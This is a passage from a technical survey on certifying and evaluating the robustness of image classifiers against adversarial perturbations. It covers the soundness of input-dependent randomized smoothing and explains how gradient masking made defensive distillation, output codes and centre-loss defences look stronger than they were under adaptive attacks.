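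Alfarra and colleagues explain the problem in a later version and add a memory to fix it. The memory stores the label and certified ball of every image the program processes. If a new image falls inside a stored ball with a different label, the program gives it the stored label and shrinks its ball to fit inside the stored one. If the image lies outside such a ball but its own ball overlaps it, the program shrinks the new ball until the overlap is gone. In their experiments, balls with different labels never overlapped, so the memory never changed a result.

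That is weak evidence that the original radii were sound, because test images are far apart and an attacker would search the space between them. Súkeník and colleagues point out that one could give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5 without overlap, whatever the classifier. With a memory to enforce the labels, this meaningless method would beat every published result.

They also object on practical grounds that the labels depend on the order in which images arrive, which gives attackers something new to exploit. For example, an attacker could submit the changed image before the program has stored the original. The memory also keeps growing, and every device that runs the classifier has to share it. They make a similar objection to a related method by Wang and colleagues, which divides the input space into stored regions. A face-recognition camera at a secure building would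 have to keep the same regions for its whole working life, because a restart would cancel the old guarantees.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), which studies noise that differs between pixels, also warns of a "soundness pitfall" in input-dependent smoothing. It requires the same smoothed classifier for the clean and the perturbed input, and notes that the existing fixes reduce performance.

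### How much the noise level may vary

Súkeník and colleagues proved that in high dimensions $\sigma$ can change only very slightly between inputs if the certificate is to hold. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so its length is almost constant, at about $55\sigma$ with a standard deviation of $0.7\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, nearly all noisy copies lie about 27.7 from the image, and with $\sigma = 0.47$ they lie about 26.1 away. A network could return "cat" for copies more than 26.6 away and "dog" for closer ones. For the same image, "cat" would then get 99.9% of the votes at $\sigma = 0.5$, and "dog" would get about 95% at $\sigma = 0.47$.

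If the top class has 99.9% of the votes, their theorem rules out any certificate for a neighbour whose noise level is less than 0.953 times the input's on CIFAR-10, or 0.994 times on ImageNet. These limits are for a distance of zero, and certifying a useful radius requires the two noise levels to be even closer.

They also built a valid method that respects these limits. Its noise level depends on an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, and can change by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy improved at low noise, where the ceiling on the radius matters most, and generally got worse at $\sigma = 0.5$. Clean accuracy didn't change significantly. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) concludes that the method avoids the dependence on order but doesn't notably improve certified accuracy.

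The limit on noise levels doesn't apply to output maps, because two maps at the same noise level are evaluated on the same distribution of noisy copies, however many pixels the image has. Their results differ only because they weight the network's scores differently.

### Certifying the choice itself

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the noise level may depend on the input as long as it is constant throughout the certified ball. To establish this, they treat the choice of noise level as a classification problem. One smoothed network, with fixed noise, picks a level such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the usual formula gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which its choice can't change. A second smoothed network classifies the image at the chosen level and gets a radius $R_c$. Within

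$$\min(R_\sigma,\ R_c)$$

neither the noise level nor the label can change. This doesn't conflict with the limits found by Súkeník and colleagues, which apply only when two inputs use different levels.

Splitting the total risk of error between the two certificates barely reduces the radius. With 100,000 copies, $\sigma = 1$ and 80% of the votes for one class, splitting the 0.001 risk equally lowers the radius from 0.8277 to 0.8267. The larger drawback is that the choice itself has to be robust. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with 10,000 copies per image. All the rows use the same denoiser, and in the last row the classifier is retrained.

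| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0 |
| Fixed noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |
| Chosen noise, same classifier | 68.34 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 7.62 | 3.54 |
| Chosen noise, retrained classifier | 70.53 | 45.27 | 24.68 | 12.46 | 6.65 |

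With the same classifier, a fixed noise of 0.5 does better than the chosen noise at every radius up to 1.5. The chosen noise is useful to someone who needs a single system that certifies both small and large radii. Sun and colleagues emphasise the comparison with Multiscale, an earlier input-dependent method. At radius 0.5, Multiscale scored 39.15% and their retrained version scored 45.27%. On ImageNet, at the same radius, Multiscale scored 55.8% and their version 60.6%, while the original classifier with a fixed noise of 0.5 scored 64.4%.

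Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. The network that chooses the level also needs training images labelled with the level that suits each one. Computing these labels for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors.

### Remedies for output maps

The published criticism of input-dependent smoothing is about noise levels. The appendix by Delattre and colleagues appears to be the only discussion of the issue for output maps, but the remedies for noise levels can be applied to output maps fairly directly.

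The simplest approach is to choose one map and one temperature on held-out images and use them for every input. Any fixed map gives a valid certificate, however it was chosen, so the held-out images are needed only to avoid overstating accuracy. Images that would do better with another map lose some of their radius. The loss should be modest, since choosing a map for each image gained only two or three points on CIFAR-10, and part of that gain came from other changes.

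A second remedy is to certify the choice of map as Sun and colleagues certify the choice of noise. Their theorem allows a different classifier for each choice, so it also covers different output maps at a single noise level. The selector could be a simple rule instead of a large network. Each noisy copy could vote for a map according to its own logits, which would need no extra runs. But the final radius could never exceed the selector's, and having many candidates, such as the 101 in the 2024 procedure, would tighten this limit. When Sun and colleagues added a fourth noise level, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.3% to 35.0%. They suggest that the best level became harder to predict and the choice harder to certify.

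The third remedy still allows a free choice of map for each input but reports a smaller radius. If every candidate map gives the same label at $x$, they all keep that label within the smallest of their radii, so the label stays the same whichever map the procedure picks for a changed image. If hardmax is one of the candidates, this radius can't be larger than the one from hard votes alone.

A closer look at the selection rule gives a better radius. Let $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest radii among the candidates at $x$, all with the same label. A shift of length $d$ can lower a map's radius by at most $d$, so the best map still has at least $R_{\max} - d$. A map that has switched to another label can have a radius of at most $d - R_{\min}$ for it. The procedure can therefore pick the wrong label only if $d - R_{\min}$ is at least $R_{\max} - d$, which means that the label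 is safe for

$$d < \frac{R_{\max} + R_{\min}}{2}.$$

For example, if hard votes certify 0.8σ and a soft score certifies 1.0σ, the valid radius is 0.9σ instead of the reported 1.0σ. A map that already gives a different label at $x$ counts as having a negative radius. In the example with classes A and B, the valid radius is therefore $(0.385 - 0.253)\sigma/2 = 0.066\sigma$, and the label changed at 0.087σ. The formula assumes exact averages, so a real program would also have to allow for sampling error in the choice of map.

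With two candidate maps, the valid radius on each image is the average of the two maps' radii. If both maps give the same label on every image in a set, the mean valid radius over that set therefore can't exceed the mean radius of the better map used alone.

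## Whether a new output map makes a classifier harder to attack

Some researchers change the output layer and its training loss to make a classifier more robust in practice, without certifying its robustness. They measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The measured value is too high whenever the attack misses an adversarial example.

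The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves the image in small steps in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, and brings it back whenever it goes beyond the allowed distance from the original. PGD needs a gradient that passes through the output map, so a new map can make the attack fail without moving the decision boundary. This seems to explain much of the apparent robustness of defensive distillation, output codes and the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss.

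### The claims

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) train a network with softmax at a high temperature, such as 100, and record its probabilities for every training image. They then train a second network of the same size at the same temperature, using these probabilities instead of the correct labels. To classify new images, they set the temperature back to 1.

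They thought this should help for two reasons. First, the recorded probabilities show which classes look alike. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1, so the second network doesn't learn to be overconfident about it. Second, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes softmax less sensitive to its input. They argued that the weights keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1, but said that this needed more analysis.

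Distillation at temperature 100 made it harder to turn an image into a chosen other class by changing at most 112 pixel values. Across 100 images and nine target classes per image, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on clean accuracy. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also resisted the fast gradient sign method, which shifts all the pixels by the same small amount.

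*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) gives each class a codeword, such as a list of 16 entries, each 1 or −1. The network produces one number between −1 and 1 for each entry. A class's score is the dot product of these numbers with its codeword. Setting negative scores to zero and dividing each score by the total gives the class probabilities.

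Verma and Swami labelled classes with codewords, any two of which differ in half their entries (8 of 16 for a 16-entry code). The usual labels, which have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, differ in only two entries. They argued that an attacker must therefore move the logits further to change the label when a classifier uses the codewords. They also split the entries among four separate networks, so that one perturbation would be less likely to corrupt many entries. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a 32-entry code had a robust accuracy of 57.4% under PGD, compared with 7.0% for softmax and 47.0% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

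Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, give each class a fixed centre in the network's final feature space. The centres have the same length and are as far apart in angle as possible. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is half the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, and the predicted label is the class with the nearest centre.

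One objection to softmax is that its log loss depends only on differences between logits, so it can keep falling as the features spread out. The centre loss packs each class tightly, which should make robust learning easier by putting more training examples in each neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, when every pixel could change by up to 8/255, robust accuracy after 50 PGD steps was 24.8% with the centre loss and 3.6% with softmax. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 92.7% and 92.9% respectively.

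Choosing the nearest centre, like using the harmonic map, gives the same kind of boundaries as a linear layer, so any extra robustness must come from training.

### What stronger attacks found

The table compares the claims with later measurements. For distillation, it shows the share of attempts that failed to produce the chosen wrong label, and for the other two defences, robust accuracy at 0.031.

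| Defence | Dataset | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | MNIST | 99.55% | 3.6% |
| Defensive distillation | CIFAR-10 | 94.89% | 0% |
| Output code, 32 entries | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | CIFAR-10 | 24.8% | under 0.5% |

The 3.6% for MNIST comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified the original attack by dividing the logits by the training temperature, following the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels.

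Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), attacks the logits directly. The attack looks for a small perturbation that brings

$$\max\big(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t\big)$$

down to zero, where $t$ is here the class the attacker wants. It succeeded on every image in both datasets. This would mean little by itself, because the attack had no size limit, but the changes stayed small. On CIFAR-10 it changed 15 pixels on average for a distilled network and 13 for an ordinary one.

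Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, including the output codes and the centre loss. They were suspicious of the codes because Verma and Swami had reported nearly 40% robust accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that size can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier then gives them all one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

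The released code computed probabilities through a numerically unstable chain of sigmoids and logarithms. Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and attacked the logits, which lowered robust accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, and robust accuracy fell below 5%.

The argument for longer codes also has a gap, because a longer code helps only if the outputs respond to different changes in the image. Suppose each output starts at 1 or −1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the image. An attacker can reach the boundary between two classes by moving to zero every output on which their codewords differ. If a single perturbation can move all these outputs at the maximum rate, it only needs to have size 1, whether the codewords differ in two entries or eight.

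Verma and Swami's own results also support this. Their 16-entry code had a robust accuracy of only 9.9% on a single network, compared with 51.5% when they split it among four. The later attack suggests that even separate networks share most of their weaknesses.

For the centre loss, Tramèr and colleagues found that the usual attack left 24% of images correctly classified, and dividing the logits by a large constant lowered this to 18%. They then minimised the distance from the image's features to the centre of each wrong class in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

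They also wrote that Pang and colleagues had not tested an attack adapted to the defence. That criticism seems unfair, because Pang and colleagues had attacked the centre loss itself and had also minimised the distance to a wrong centre, which left 26.6% of images correctly classified. But they apparently aimed at only one wrong class per image. If attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong classes failed independently 26.6% of the time, all nine would fail on fewer than 1 image in 100,000. Real failures aren't independent, but trying every class can clearly make a large difference.

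### Why a flat output hides a nearby boundary

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit lead of 1, and the lead falls by 2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The decision boundary is then 0.5 away at any temperature. The log loss, which PGD usually follows, rises in that direction at a rate of $2(1-p)/t$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $t$ is again the temperature:

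| Temperature | Probability of the wrong class | Slope of the log loss | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-42}$ | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-85}$ | 0.5 |

PGD rescales its steps to a fixed length, so even a tiny slope would be enough if the computer could represent it. But the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so in the bottom row the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The slope of the logit lead is 2 in every row, so an attack on the logit lead still has a gradient to use.

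Defensive distillation trains a network with softmax at a high temperature and then runs it at temperature 1. Training at temperature 100 can make the logits about 100 times larger, which offsets the temperature. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482 on average, a factor of 83, so running this network at temperature 1 is like running an ordinary one at about 0.012. Papernot and colleagues had measured average gradients below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the network had become smoother. It was flat around those images, but softmax with such large logits is very steep near the decision boundary.

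The centre loss matches the bottom row. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Rescaling these logits recovered only six percentage points, so saturation only partly explains why the original attacks failed.

An attack that uses the logits can still fail if it doesn't track the gap between the target's logit and the largest other logit, which decides the label. An earlier version of the pixel attack used the logits but still failed on distilled networks, because it treated all changes in them as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15, although that class had no chance of being predicted.

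A valid Lipschitz certificate does not overstate robustness where the output map is locally flat, because it uses the steepest slope anywhere. Softmax at temperature 0.01 has a Lipschitz constant of 50, however flat it is at a particular image.

### What training can still change

An order-preserving output map added after training leaves every prediction unchanged, but a map used during training changes the weights the classifier learns. The output layer may therefore still affect robustness, even though these defences failed. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness, but that this would need to be confirmed with strong attacks.

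The distillation results are weak evidence of such an effect. With randomly chosen target classes, the average Euclidean size of the perturbation needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, an increase of about 80% on the latter. Carlini and Wagner say that distillation added almost no value, which is fair in practical terms, because a perturbation of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 3 steps out of 255. The comparison used one network of each kind per dataset, so chance may explain some of the difference. Temperature probably doesn't explain it, at least on MNIST, where its correlation with the perturbation size was −0.05 for temperatures from 1 to 100.

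Better evidence comes from Prach and Lampert's Lipschitz networks, whose certified accuracy depended strongly on the offset and temperature of the training loss.

Pang and colleagues also combined the centre loss with training on adversarial examples. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was 53.5%, compared with 47.8% for the same training with softmax. Tramèr and colleagues report no attack on this combination, but they found that many other defences reduced robustness when added to adversarial training.

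Two studies from 2025 again find that a high training temperature helps. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) reports better resistance to image corruptions and untargeted PGD attacks, and finds that high temperatures can also improve adversarial training. Hidden gradients could explain the gain under PGD, so it needs checking with an attack on the logit lead. They can't explain the gain on corrupted images, because the corruptions are made without using gradients.

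*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) trains text classifiers at a temperature of 10 and finds that higher temperatures generally improve robustness. Attacks on text often swap words and keep the swaps that lower the correct class's probability. If that probability stays at 1.000 after every swap, the attack cannot use it to choose between swaps, so saturation could explain this result too. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) continues the work on codes by learning them instead of fixing them in advance.

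No published study appears to test sparsemax or entmax output layers under AutoAttack or under attacks designed for them. A careless test would make both look more robust than they are. The sparsemax loss can reach exactly zero, so its gradient in the two-class example vanishes at a temperature of 1, even without rounding. PGD on this loss would stall on every image where the correct class leads by enough to make the loss zero.

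### Evidence that would count

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. If an output map keeps the order of the logits, the natural attack is to reduce the correct logit's lead over each rival in turn. Maps that don't keep this order need a different attack. For example, an attack on the logit lead of a network trained with Taylor softmax would target the wrong boundary. A fair test would also require training several networks with each map, keeping everything else the same, and counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

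Some checks of a defence's robustness need no gradient through the defended network. Multiplying the logits by a constant shouldn't change the measured robustness, and accuracy should fall to chance when the attacker can turn every image grey. Perturbations made on an ordinary network shouldn't fool the defended one, but Carlini and Wagner's fooled the distilled network every time when they required the wrong class's logit to lead by 40 on the ordinary network. A lead of 20 was enough to fool another ordinary network.

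Even a well-designed attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, so a missing certificate doesn't show that a defence has failed. The most convincing result would be a network with the new map whose certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy of an otherwise identical softmax network under the best known attack. A stronger attack found later could only lower the softmax network's accuracy, so it couldn't overturn the result.
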